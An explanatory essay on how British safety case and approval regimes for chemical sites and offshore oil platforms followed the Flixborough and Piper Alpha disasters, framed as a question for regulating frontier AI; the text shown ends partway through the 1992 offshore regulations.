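# The disasters behind Britain's safety case laws, and frontier AI without a comparable catastrophe

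## Safety cases, approval regimes and focusing events

In Britain, a company may not run an oil platform in the North Sea until a regulator has accepted its written argument that the platform is safe. Engineers and regulators call this argument a safety case. Nuclear sites face a similar requirement, and large chemical sites a slightly less strict one. Much of this law followed disasters, including the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, and the rail crashes at Clapham Junction in 1988 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Whether governments impose such regimes only after a catastrophe matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Britain had not begun to license these models by December 2026.

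Testing the conclusion takes some vocabulary. People use "safety case" for several different legal demands, and "disasters lead to regulation" for several different claims.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The document has to explain why the results show that the risk is acceptable, so test results alone do not qualify, and neither does a checklist of good practices that the developer has followed.

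A hypothetical company wants to store 500 tonnes of a flammable solvent in a tank at the edge of a town. Its claim is that storing up to that amount in that tank poses a low enough risk to staff and neighbours to satisfy the law. Its argument might be that a serious fire needs a large spill, which would most likely come from overfilling, and that two level sensors, each able to stop the flow through its own valve, make overfilling very unlikely. If the tank overflows anyway, a surrounding wall holds the liquid, and the nearest houses are too far away for a fire inside the wall to injure anyone in them. The evidence consists of test records for the sensors and valves, a calculation of how much the wall can hold, and a model of the heat from a fire.

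A good regulator checks how such an argument gets from its evidence to its conclusion. Suppose each sensor fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the two fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 times. But if both draw power from one supply that is dead one time in 1,000, the chance that both fail is about 0.001 + 0.0001, or roughly 1 in 900. That is eleven times as high, even though every test record in the file is still accurate. The mistake is the assumption that the sensors fail independently, and a reader can find it only because the company had to set out its reasoning.

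Safety cases cover management as well as hardware. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the company must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how bad each accident would be, and taken or planned suitable measures to control the risks. It must also show that its management system is adequate, that it manages its contractors properly, and that it has arranged for sufficiently independent people to audit the system.

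### Who makes the case, and how safe is safe enough

The duty holder is the company or person legally required to show safety. Offshore, that means the operator of a production platform, or the owner of an installation that does not produce, such as a mobile drilling rig. Peter Wilkinson, a former British safety case regulator, explained this choice in a seminar paper, *Safety Cases* (2002). He argued that whoever creates a risk should manage it, and that only the operator knows the plant well enough to do so, since the regulator can never be there all the time.

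The usual British standard is that the duty holder must cut risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal set the test in Edwards v National Coal Board in 1949. The duty holder must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and can decline to act only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, gives its staff two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*, whose title abbreviates "as low as reasonably practicable". Spending £1 million is obviously out of proportion if it spares five workers bruised knees, but not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

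The British test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a safety measure if its benefit B exceeds its cost C. Under the British test, the company must adopt the measure unless C is greater than D × B, where D is the disproportion the law tolerates and is larger than 1. A valve that costs £3 million and prevents harm worth £2 million fails the ordinary test, but the law may still require it. D grows with the initial risk, and HSE offers no simple formula for it. In most cases inspectors skip the arithmetic and ask whether the company follows recognised good practice. Where a technology is too new to have any, they compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. HSE tells its staff to expect that accidents will sometimes happen even where a company has done everything the law requires.

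The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, a professor emeritus at the Australian National University, explained the British and Australian model to American readers after the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Explaining "Safety Case"*, Hopkins (2012) calls "gross disproportion" as vague as the phrase it is meant to explain. He is even more critical of attempts to make it precise by putting a monetary value on lives, and reports that the British offshore regulator has moved away from such calculations towards good industry practice.

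A duty to do what is reasonably practicable is an example of goal-setting regulation, which specifies the result and leaves the method to the duty holder, whereas a prescriptive rule specifies the method. Wilkinson illustrates the difference with two examples from factory law. The Power Press Regulations 1965 forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 required only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the duty holder to work out which parts those were and how to fence them. Wilkinson does not consider prescriptive rules outdated. Many people credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, although Wilkinson doubts that they would have worked as well without active inspectors.

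Safety case law combines goal-setting with prescription. The law sets the goal and the company chooses the method, but the company must then follow that method. Under the 2015 offshore regulations, a duty holder that departs from the procedures in its accepted safety case can be prosecuted. It has a defence if following them would have made people less safe and there was no time to revise the safety case. Hopkins points out that governments also keep some purely prescriptive rules, such as lists of the incidents that companies must report.

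### Notification, safety report, acceptance and licence

Notification is the lightest of the four demands. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) cover onshore sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. They require a company planning a new site to tell the regulator, before construction, who it is, what substances the site will hold and in what quantities, what it will do with them, and what lies nearby. Notification does not require the company to argue that the site is safe or to wait for a reply.

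COMAH sites with the largest inventories must also send a safety report. Its content is very close to that of a safety case, since the operator must demonstrate that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them, but its legal effect is weaker. As made in 2015, the COMAH regulations bar a new site from starting construction or operation until the regulator has sent its conclusions on the report, but those conclusions need not be favourable for the site to go ahead. The regulator is required to prohibit operation only where the company's precautions are "seriously deficient".

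Acceptance is the regulator's formal decision that a safety case meets the legal test, and operating without it is unlawful. Under the offshore regulations, the operator of a new North Sea production platform must normally send the regulator its safety case at least six months before starting up, and may not operate the platform until the regulator has accepted the case. After that, the operator must review the case at least every five years and obtain acceptance for any material change. If the regulator orders a revision and finds the result unacceptable, it may suspend the whole safety case, and the platform must then stop operating.

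A licence is permission for a particular holder to carry out an activity, usually with conditions that last as long as the permission does. Not every licence requires a safety case (a driving licence depends on a test), but a nuclear site licence does. Before the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants a site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, it must be satisfied with the installation's safety case and the suitability of the site, according to ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites*. ONR then attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence. Several of these require the holder to produce and use safety cases, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers.

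Under an approval regime, the law forbids an activity until a regulator has licensed it or accepted its safety case. Offshore acceptance and nuclear licensing qualify, but notification alone does not. The COMAH safety report narrowly fails to qualify because the company needs the regulator's response but not its approval. Specialists often draw the line elsewhere. Wilkinson uses "safety case" for safety reports too, and Hopkins calls COMAH a safety case regime. Where the line is drawn determines whether a count of regimes that followed disasters includes the chemical industry.

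A label can also understate a regulator's power. An offshore company about to drill a well only has to "notify" the regulator, normally 21 days ahead, but it may not begin if the regulator objects to the contents of the notice. The regulator therefore has a veto, though the company needs no formal acceptance if the regulator stays silent.

None of these laws is based on statistical proof that it prevents disasters. Hopkins quotes a study that HSE commissioned in 2006, which found no direct evidence that COMAH was reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers had not expected to find any, because such accidents are too rare. A government deciding whether to legislate therefore has to rely on something else, such as expert opinion, the example of other industries, or a recent catastrophe.

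### Public inquiries and focusing events

After a British disaster, ministers often set up a public inquiry, which is an official investigation that hears evidence in public and recommends changes. A judge or senior lawyer usually leads it. An inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel witnesses to appear and organisations to hand over documents, but it cannot rule on civil or criminal liability or change the law. Ministers decide which recommendations to take up. They can make some changes through regulations if existing Acts give them the power, but Parliament must pass any new Act.

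The 2015 offshore regulations were made in the ordinary way. HSE consulted and submitted proposals, the Secretary of State made the regulations on 19 March 2015 and laid them before Parliament four days later, and they came into force that July. An inquiry's recommendation is therefore evidence about the cause of a law but not a full explanation, which must also cover why ministers chose to act on it. In the United States, the presidential commission on the Macondo blowout strongly recommended an approach similar to North Sea safety cases, but Hopkins, writing in 2012, found that little had come of it.

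Political scientists call an accident like Macondo a focusing event, meaning a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time and that draws attention to a problem. An explosion at a chemical works fits this definition, but asbestos disease does not, even though it has killed far more people in Britain, because those deaths have been spread over several decades.

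### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that disasters often precede approval regimes. A dated list of every British approval regime would refute it if most had no disaster in the same industry in the years just before. Both "disaster" and "just before" need to be defined in advance, because in a dangerous industry a search that goes back twenty years and counts small accidents will nearly always find something. Even if most regimes did follow disasters, that would not establish much unless disasters were rarer in the periods when no new law followed.

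The causal version is that disasters bring about approval regimes, so that without the disaster the law would have come later, in another form, or never. Writers can easily make this claim without meaning to. Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, an article by a safety consultancy, describes the spread of safety cases as "often provoked by high-profile accidents", which is a claim about cause ("provoked") as well as frequency ("often"). Buhl and colleagues also give a causal account, in which accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s discredited the older habit of following design rules and safety cases emerged as the alternative.

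The best evidence against the claim that a disaster caused a particular law would be documents showing that the government had already committed to the same law on the same timetable. Documents showing only that the idea was already in circulation would refute the claim that the disaster supplied the law's content, but the disaster could still have sped up its passage. Wilkinson describes something similar onshore, where the principles behind the chemical site rules go back to a committee under Lord Robens that reported in 1972, two years before Flixborough. The committee was a planned review of safety law and was not prompted by a disaster.

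The strongest version of the claim is that no approval regime arises without a disaster. A single clear counterexample would refute it, but nuclear licensing is not a clear one. Although the 1965 Act came before Flixborough and all the later disasters, Parliament had passed an earlier nuclear licensing Act in 1959, two years after a serious reactor fire at Windscale in Cumbria.

A better candidate is the 2026 extension of Britain's offshore safety case rules to carbon dioxide storage under the seabed and offshore hydrogen production. HSE (2026) decided to extend the rules because both activities could cause significant damage to people or the environment. The planned British projects were not yet fully operational. HSE's consultation drew 77 responses, and it recorded no significant objections to the extension. The change took effect on 6 April 2026, and operators must now have safety cases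 (HSE, *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*).

Britain put two new industries under an approval regime before either had a disaster in British waters. This refutes the necessity claim if it means that each industry must first have its own catastrophe. It is still consistent with the narrower claim that a country needs a disaster to create its first approval regime, because HSE was extending rules introduced for the oil industry after Piper Alpha.

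## Flixborough, 1974, and the ten years to the 1984 major hazard regulations

On 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough, near Scunthorpe in eastern England, and killed 28 people. Britain first required large chemical sites to submit safety reports in December 1984, under regulations that implemented a European directive named after an accident in Italy. It is therefore hard to say how much of the law Flixborough caused. Reformers were already at work before the explosion, and another disaster happened before ministers had finished responding to it.

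### The bypass and the explosion

The works belonged to Nypro (UK), a company owned by Dutch State Mines and Britain's National Coal Board. It made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. An extension finished in 1972 introduced a new process that reacted air with cyclohexane, a liquid that burns much like petrol. According to the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the Court of Inquiry, six reactors held this liquid at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kilograms per square centimetre (kg/cm²). They stood in a descending row, so the cyclohexane flowed from one to the next by gravity. The 28-inch pipes between them contained bellows, flexible metal sleeves that let the pipework expand as it heated.

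On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and the next morning they found a crack about six feet long. Managers decided that day to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart. Only one person at the meeting was seriously worried about restarting before anyone had found the cause of the crack or inspected the other five reactors. The post of works engineer was vacant, and nobody on site had both the training and the authority to deal with a difficult mechanical engineering problem. The court believed that a qualified works engineer would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors. That would have kept the plant shut for several days and given the staff time to design the bypass properly.

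The openings measured 28 inches, but the widest suitable pipe on site measured 20. Because the openings were at different heights, workers welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff checked that a straight pipe of that width could carry the flow and withstand the pressure, but nobody calculated the forces on a bent pipe between two bellows.

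The pressure P, acting on the cross-section A of the bellows, pushed on each end of the pipe with a force PA of about 38 tonnes. In a straight pipe these two forces would have cancelled out, but in the dog-leg they were a vertical distance 2e apart, so they tended to turn the pipe with a moment of PA × 2e. To balance this, the bellows, whose centres were a distance 2L apart, each had to bear a sideways force F = PA × e/L, or about 2.8 tonnes. Bellows are not meant to bear any sideways force. The manufacturer's guide warned against putting two of them out of line in one pipe without adequate support, but Nypro's engineers had not consulted it. The pipe rested on scaffolding poles that were adequate only for holding it during assembly.

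Staff tested the bypass for leaks at 9 kg/cm². The British Standard called for a strength test at more than 11 kg/cm², the pressure at which the plant's safety valves opened. The court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

The plant was running again by 1 April, and the bypass held for two months. At the end of May staff shut the plant down to repair another leak. They were heating it up again on 1 June when the bypass tore away and left two 28-inch openings. A cloud of cyclohexane vapour formed, ignited and exploded at about 4.53 pm with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room, where nobody survived. The explosion damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories, but nobody outside the works died. Many more people would have been on site on a working day.

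The explosion also destroyed the control room's records, so the court had to reconstruct the final hours. When engineers tested a replica of the bypass, its bellows buckled at 9.8 kg/cm² but did not burst until 14.6, well above the safety valve setting. The replica could not reproduce the real conditions exactly, and despite the test result the court concluded that the bypass had failed first. It admitted that this was improbable, but the alternative proposed by an expert for Nypro, that a smaller pipe had ruptured earlier, required a series of improbable events.

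### The Court of Inquiry's narrow task

Michael Foot, the employment secretary, appointed the court on 27 June 1974 under the Factories Act 1961, with the barrister Roger Parker as chairman. It sat for 70 days, heard 173 witnesses and reported the following April. Foot had asked it to establish the causes quickly and to point out any immediate lessons. The court decided not to investigate general policy on the siting, layout and construction of such plants, because taking evidence about practice around the world would have delayed the report by many months. Foot had also announced a separate expert committee on those questions.

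The court's main conclusion gave little support to anyone who wanted a regulator to approve chemical plants. It found no unacceptable risk in the plant as originally designed and built. It attributed the disaster to a coincidence of unlikely errors in one modification, which it thought very unlikely to happen again. It recommended that companies design and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant, and that a competent person inspect pressurised systems after any significant change.

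If the court was right about the design, a regulator could reasonably have accepted a safety case for the new plant in 1972. That safety case would have helped in March 1974 only if it had committed Nypro to a procedure for checking modifications and Nypro had followed the procedure under pressure to restart. In *Flixborough*, a review written forty years after the disaster, the chemical engineer Turney argues that such a procedure, combined with sound design principles, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster.

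However, the Department of Employment report also says that nobody involved in designing or building the plant had considered that a major disaster could happen instantly. The court called the site "fortunate" because fields surrounded it, and asked the expert committee to urgently consider where companies should put such plants and their control rooms.

Part of the chemical industry was already subject to a licensing law before the disaster, but the court also found that this law had failed at Flixborough. Under the Petroleum (Consolidation) Act 1928, local authorities were supposed to control the storage of flammable liquids by issuing licences. Nypro had about 434,000 gallons on site, but its licences covered only 8,500. The unlicensed storage had no effect on the explosion, but the court called a licensing system this ineffective "clearly useless".

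### Reforms already under way

Officials had been warning about large chemical plants for years before Flixborough. *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, a December 1984 paper by Barrell, an HSE specialist, traces public discussion of the danger in Britain to the Chief Inspector of Factories' annual report for 1967. Plants had grown larger for economies of scale, and many stood close to housing. In 1972 the Department of the Environment sent local authorities a circular that defined major hazards and urged them to consult the Factory Inspectorate before granting planning permission for one.

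The Robens committee, which the government had appointed in 1970 to review workplace safety law, also reported in 1972. It found 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations, which it considered too numerous and too elaborate. It proposed a single Act with broad duties, goal-setting regulations beneath it, and a national safety authority. It also suggested a specialist unit to investigate major hazards. Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, traces this reform to the 1960s, when officials who had wanted to tidy up the law were drawn into a wider argument about risk and the role of the state.

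The resulting Health and Safety at Work Bill was before Parliament when Flixborough exploded. Turney lists the Act among the developments that followed the disaster, which is correct about the date but could mislead readers into thinking the disaster caused it. Two HSE officials, Williams (1992) in *Major Hazards* and Allison (1995) in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*, wrongly place the explosion after the creation of HSE and the Health and Safety Commission, which supervised HSE. The Commission began work in October 1974 and HSE in January 1975, and the Act came fully into force that April.

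The disaster does not seem to have changed the Bill much. When the Labour MP Bob Cryer told Foot that it would not prevent another Flixborough, Foot defended it and promised to apply the lessons through regulations, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament. In the same statement, he named licensing especially hazardous plants as one possible step. Section 15 of the Act gave ministers the power to do this. Harold Walker, a junior employment minister, confirmed in May 1975 that it allowed regulations requiring a licence for any activity (Hansard, 1975). Ministers could therefore have put chemical plants under an approval regime without another Act of Parliament.

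### The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards

Foot had hoped that the expert committee would start work within weeks, but it did not start until January 1975. Its chairman, Bryan Harvey, was a former Chief Inspector of Factories who had repeatedly warned about large chemical plants in the late 1960s (Sirrs, 2016, *Health and Safety in the British Regulatory State, 1961–2001*).

When the committee published its first report, in May 1976, no law required chemical companies to tell the safety regulator what hazardous materials they held. Jim McQuaid, a former chief scientist of HSE, told Sirrs that regulators "didn't really know what was going on behind the factory fence". The committee proposed that companies holding more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance should notify HSE and carry out a "hazard survey" describing how they controlled the dangers. HSE would be able to demand a more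 detailed assessment if the survey didn't satisfy it. The committee also wanted emergency plans and greater distances between plants and housing, to limit the harm from any accident that still happened.

In its second report, in 1979, the committee that ministers had created because of Flixborough argued against strict licensing, the strongest remedy Foot had mentioned after the disaster. It favoured "supervised self-regulation". According to Lord Cullen's *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), the committee thought that strongly interventionist licensing tended to shift responsibility from the operator to the regulator and that it discouraged innovation.

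The third and last report, in 1984, listed four elements of control: identifying hazards, recognising them, removing them or making accidents less likely, and limiting the consequences. It also proposed further research. But by then the government was already committed to implementing the European directive.

### Why the regulations took ten years

The Health and Safety Commission published draft regulations in 1978 with the committee's three levels: notification, survey and detailed assessment. HSE had by then tried out some hazard surveys, with uneven results. Barrell reports in *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey)* that some companies had listed possible causes of an accident, such as corrosion or operator error, without explanation. A significant number had based their surveys on assumptions for which they gave no data, and HSE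 could check these only with disproportionate effort. If the law had required hundreds of surveys at once, HSE might have received many that it could not assess.

The Court of Inquiry had also noted how little anyone knew about when a vapour cloud in the open air would explode. From 1976 HSE studied the risks at Canvey Island in Essex, where 31,500 people lived beside large stores of oil, gas and chemicals. McQuaid remembered this as the first attempt outside nuclear power and the space programme to estimate the probabilities of particular accidents. The local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, kept pressing ministers and HSE for action.

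Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. Walker told MPs in 1975 that the committee should not rush, because a wrong decision could misdirect resources. In March 1978 ministers expected its second report that summer (Hansard, 1978), but it came out the following year. In February 1982, nearly six years after the first report, an environment minister was still considering the committee's recommendations on planning permission (Hansard, 1982). The notification rules became law that year, more than eight years after the explosion, and took effect in 1983. They required operators of about 1,750 sites to report to HSE, which gave the regulator a legal right to know where the hazardous sites were.

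Staff cuts are a less convincing explanation. Sirrs reports that HSE lost inspectors and expertise in the early 1980s, but that the number working on nuclear and hazardous installations rose in 1982–83 while the total fell by 3 per cent.

On 10 July 1976, a chemical reactor at Seveso, near Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin, which is highly toxic. The accident contaminated almost 2,000 hectares and led to the deaths of more than 70,000 animals, although the authorities reported no human deaths. The European Commission decided to propose a directive on major industrial hazards. According to Williams, this decision changed Britain's plan to follow notification with hazard survey regulations for sites holding at least ten times the notification threshold. The member states adopted the "Seveso" directive in June 1982. Britain implemented it through the Control of Industrial Major Accident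 Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH), which ministers laid before Parliament on 18 December 1984.

The committee had proposed notification and hazard surveys two months before the Seveso accident, so Britain cannot have taken the main idea from Seveso. Britain largely influenced the European rules instead. Williams and Allison both say that British thinking shaped the directive. They were HSE officials and had reason to be proud of it, but Sirrs, a historian, also concludes that British experience helped shape the European rules. Waiting for the directive may have delayed the British regulations, but the directive also turned a British proposal that ministers could have dropped into a legal obligation.

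Some version of the directive would probably have reached Britain in the 1980s even if the bypass at Flixborough had held, because it bound every member state, including those that had not had a similar disaster. That version might have been different, though, since the committee would not have existed to influence it. Peter Bottomley, the minister who announced CIMAH, presented it both as the implementation of the directive and as part of a British framework developed over ten years (Hansard (1984)).

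What happened before and after Flixborough is better evidence of its influence. Seven years of warnings before the explosion had produced a planning circular and a recommendation for a specialist unit. Within four weeks of it, Foot had announced the expert committee and a major hazards organisation inside his department, and within two years the committee had published a strategy. Barrell, who worked on major hazards at HSE, believed that Flixborough had focused attention more than any other event and had created a "political" will for control. The explosion seems to have turned an official concern into a legislative programme, while Europe largely determined when the programme became law and in what form.

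### A safety report without acceptance

Every site under CIMAH had to identify its major hazards and show that it controlled them. The most hazardous sites also had to write emergency plans, inform their neighbours and send HSE a safety report. Barrell put their number at about 250 sites with large inventories and about 1,000 with smaller amounts of especially dangerous materials. New sites had to comply at least three months before starting up. When Barrell was writing, existing sites had until 1 January 1989 to send in their safety reports, more than fourteen years after the explosion.

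Officials and ministers often called these reports safety cases, but HSE did not have to accept them. Cullen explained that HSE could demand improvements until it was satisfied with the information, without formally approving the report. Allison contrasted this with the offshore rules of 1992, which did require acceptance. Sirrs overstates what CIMAH required when he describes the onshore system as one in which regulators approved safety cases before hazardous work could proceed. Flixborough therefore led to safety reports but not to an approval regime.

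The member states revised the directive after two accidents abroad, changing its quantity thresholds in 1987 after the Bhopal gas leak in India and extending it to many more storage sites in 1988 after a warehouse fire in Switzerland. Britain implemented a second directive in 1999 by replacing CIMAH with the first COMAH regulations. These required less hazardous sites to have a policy for preventing major accidents, and the most hazardous ones to say more about their management in their safety reports. Allison had expected COMAH to narrow the gap with the offshore regime by making companies prove to HSE that they had taken all necessary measures. The 2015 version, which implemented a third directive, mainly updated the classification of dangerous substances and gave the public more information, and it still did not require acceptance of safety reports.

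## Piper Alpha, 1988, and the offshore safety case

Britain's 1984 rules for chemical sites required companies to submit safety reports but did not require the regulator to accept them. On 6 July 1988, fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and 167 men died. In 1992, ministers made acceptance compulsory for offshore oil and gas. Piper Alpha has a stronger claim than any other British disaster to have caused an approval regime, but the judge who proposed the new law took much of its design from the chemical industry.

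### The leak, the fire and the failed evacuation

Occidental Petroleum (Caledonia) operated Piper Alpha, which stood about 110 miles from Aberdeen and had 226 people on board that evening. Two pumps, A and B, handled condensate, a flammable liquid that was mainly propane. Pump A was out of service for maintenance, and workers had also removed its relief valve, which protects the pipework from excess pressure. They had fitted a metal plate, known as a blind flange, in its place, but the plate was loose.

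Platforms use a permit-to-work system to stop anyone from starting equipment that others are repairing. Pump A had one permit for the pump repair and another for the valve. The valve job was unfinished when the day shift ended, so the supervisor suspended its permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff. At the handover, the outgoing shift mentioned the pump but not the valve. Neither permit referred to the other, and staff had probably filed them in different places, according to *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), in which CCPS, an American engineering body, summarises the public inquiry's findings.

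Pump B stopped at about 9.45 pm and would not restart. The night shift knew pump A was down for maintenance, but the work had not begun, so it was reasonable to consider using it (The Chemical Engineer, *Piper Alpha*). They could not have known from the permits that the valve was missing, and the loose plate was hard to see from the pump. When they started pump A, condensate escaped past the plate and exploded. As little as 30 kilograms may have leaked, over about 30 seconds (Loss Prevention Bulletin). This is only the most likely sequence, because the key witnesses died and most of the equipment stayed on the seabed.

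The explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room. Staff had switched the diesel fire pumps to manual control to protect divers working nearby, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. The pumps might not have helped much anyway, because tests in May 1988 had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the part of the platform where the fire was worst.

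Piper Alpha was also the hub of a network of pipelines. The explosion broke its oil lines, and oil from the pipelines fed the fire while two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, continued production. Their managers knew Piper Alpha was in trouble but not how serious it was, and they expected its crew to tell them if they needed to stop. But the explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications, and the two platforms took 30 to 60 minutes to shut down. The fire meanwhile weakened the risers, the pipes that carried gas between the seabed and the platform. When they burst, gas burned at a rate equal to the consumption of the whole United Kingdom. Nobody could have cut off this fuel quickly, since releasing the pressure in the gas pipelines would have taken several days.

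Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block, as they had been trained to do, and waited for instructions, but none came. Smoke killed 81 men there. The heat kept helicopters and most ships away, and two rescuers were among the dead. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes or hoses or jumped into the sea.

Occidental had received warnings about both the permits and the pipelines. After a worker died in September 1987, a court fined the company in a case involving its permit system, but the company made no substantial improvements. About a year before the disaster, an engineering report warned managers that a large gas fire could prevent a safe evacuation, but they thought such a fire unlikely.

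### An oil licence that did not test safety

Britain had required a licence for offshore oil and gas production since 1964, but the government did not have to judge whether a company could operate safely before granting one. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, reports that ministers copied the licence terms almost word for word from onshore clauses dating from 1935. Companies had to obey the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told them to follow an industry code that had no legal force. The only penalty for ignoring the code seems to have been loss of the licence, which would usually have been far too severe.

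In December 1965 BP's drilling rig Sea Gem sank in the North Sea, and thirteen men died. The inquiry called for a legal code with credible penalties, and Parliament responded with the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971. The Act put one manager in charge of safety on each installation, with powers similar to those of a ship's captain, but left the detailed rules to later regulations. Officials took until 1980 to complete eleven sets of regulations. The first to deal with everyday working safety appeared in 1976, the year Piper Alpha began producing oil, and the last covered the control of wells. The Act and its regulations were prescriptive and did not require a safety case.

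The 1971 Act conflicted with British safety policy almost from the start. While Parliament was debating it, the Robens committee was preparing to argue that Britain had too many detailed safety rules. In 1977, ministers extended the general duties of the resulting 1974 Act to offshore work but kept the detailed offshore rules. The Department of Energy's Petroleum Engineering Division enforced both, although it also licensed exploration and production.

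Ministers had a chance to correct this after the 1977 oil well blowout at Ekofisk Bravo, in Norwegian waters. The Labour government set up a committee on offshore safety under J. H. Burgoyne, which reported in 1980. A majority wanted the Department of Energy to remain in charge of safety. Two members dissented and warned of possible "shared values and membership of closed groups" between the regulator and the industry. The Conservative government that had since taken office accepted the majority view.

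People disagree about what else the Burgoyne committee achieved. In a Commons exchange in November 1990, the Labour MP Frank Dobson said that it had recommended goal-setting regulation and that ministers had done virtually nothing about it (Hansard (1990)). Paterson gives the committee less credit, arguing that it saw the conflict between the two sets of rules but recommended keeping both. On either account, officials were familiar with the idea of goal-setting offshore years before Piper Alpha.

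They could also draw on working examples of safety assessment. Norway's Petroleum Directorate had issued guidelines in 1981 under which companies assessed a new platform's major accident risks while still choosing its basic design. Britain's own example, CIMAH, applied to chemical sites but not offshore. Barrell (1992) notes this in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* but gives no reason for it.

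### Lord Cullen's case against detailed rules

A week after the fire, the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, set up a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge who later led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Cullen's terms of reference covered both the causes of the disaster and how to prevent similar accidents, so he could design a new system of regulation himself. The Flixborough court had concentrated on causes and left general policy to a separate committee. Cullen's inquiry lasted 13 months.

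The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the fire. Cullen found that its inspectors had missed clear and easily discovered faults. He called the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. The department had too few inspectors and gave them too little guidance, but Cullen also questioned whether this type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety. An inspector who looked at a sample of equipment could confirm that Occidental had a permit system but might not learn that staff routinely ignored its procedures.

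Cullen had a similar objection to prescriptive rules. According to Vielvoye (1990), who covered the report for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, he thought, among other things, that the rules imposed solutions instead of setting objectives, fell behind the technology, and discouraged companies from trying something better. He also thought companies could come to mistake compliance for safety. Paterson adds that Cullen considered such rules poorly suited to dangers that arise when parts of an installation affect one another. The fire pumps are an example, because the setting that protected the divers left the platform without water to fight the fire. Cullen still wanted some detailed rules to supplement goal-setting regulations.

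His first nine recommendations dealt with the safety case. Recommendation 1 was that the law should require the operator to submit one for every installation. Under recommendation 2, the operator would have to demonstrate three main things:

- its management system was adequate to make the design and operation of the installation safe
- it had identified the potential major hazards and provided suitable controls
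- in a major emergency, people would have a temporary safe refuge and a way to evacuate, escape and be rescued

The refuge was a response to the deaths in the accommodation block. It would have to protect people while they worked out what was happening and prepared to leave. Operators would use quantified risk assessment to show that it could do this. The method estimates how often accidents will happen and how many people they will kill. Under recommendations 8 and 9, safety cases would need the regulator's acceptance. A new installation could not start operating without it, and operators of existing installations would have to submit their cases as soon as practicable.

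Cullen also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to a new division of HSE. Paterson describes the department's responsibility for both production and safety as a potential conflict of interest, but this does not seem to have been the deciding reason for the move. John Wakeham, energy secretary when Cullen reported, told MPs that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety and had recommended the transfer only "on balance". Wakeham had an interest in defending his department, but his account fits Cullen's argument, which was mainly about the method of regulation.

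MPs also argued about staffing. Dobson said the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster, and that nine of the 46 posts in its safety section were vacant. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. The two men were counting different jobs at different dates, but Wakeham admitted the department had struggled to recruit.

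### Acceptance becomes law

Wakeham published Cullen's report on 12 November 1990 and accepted all 106 recommendations the same day. The operators' association welcomed them. James Wallace, the MP for Orkney and Shetland, said many people would ask why it took a disaster on this scale to prompt such a review.

On 1 April 1991, without waiting for new legislation, the government moved the Department of Energy's offshore safety staff to HSE. Tony Barrell, the HSE specialist who had written about chemical hazards in the 1980s, became head of the new Offshore Safety Division. The division began with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors. Barrell planned to have about 400 staff by April 1994, and the government promised to raise the division's budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

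The Offshore Safety Act followed in March 1992. It gave HSE its own legal power to enforce offshore safety law and brought the older offshore legislation under the 1974 Act. Ministers could then replace the old rules with regulations made under section 15 of that Act. Michael Foot's department had described this power after Flixborough but had not used it to license chemical plants. A second Act, also passed in March 1992, protected offshore safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job.

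HSE received more than 100 responses to its draft safety case regulations. Some companies thought the refuge proposals were too prescriptive and suited only large production platforms. Others thought HSE relied too heavily on quantified risk assessment. Barrell replied that the operator would decide what refuge an installation needed, but he refused to make every standard negotiable. He agreed that risk calculations were no substitute for engineering judgement.

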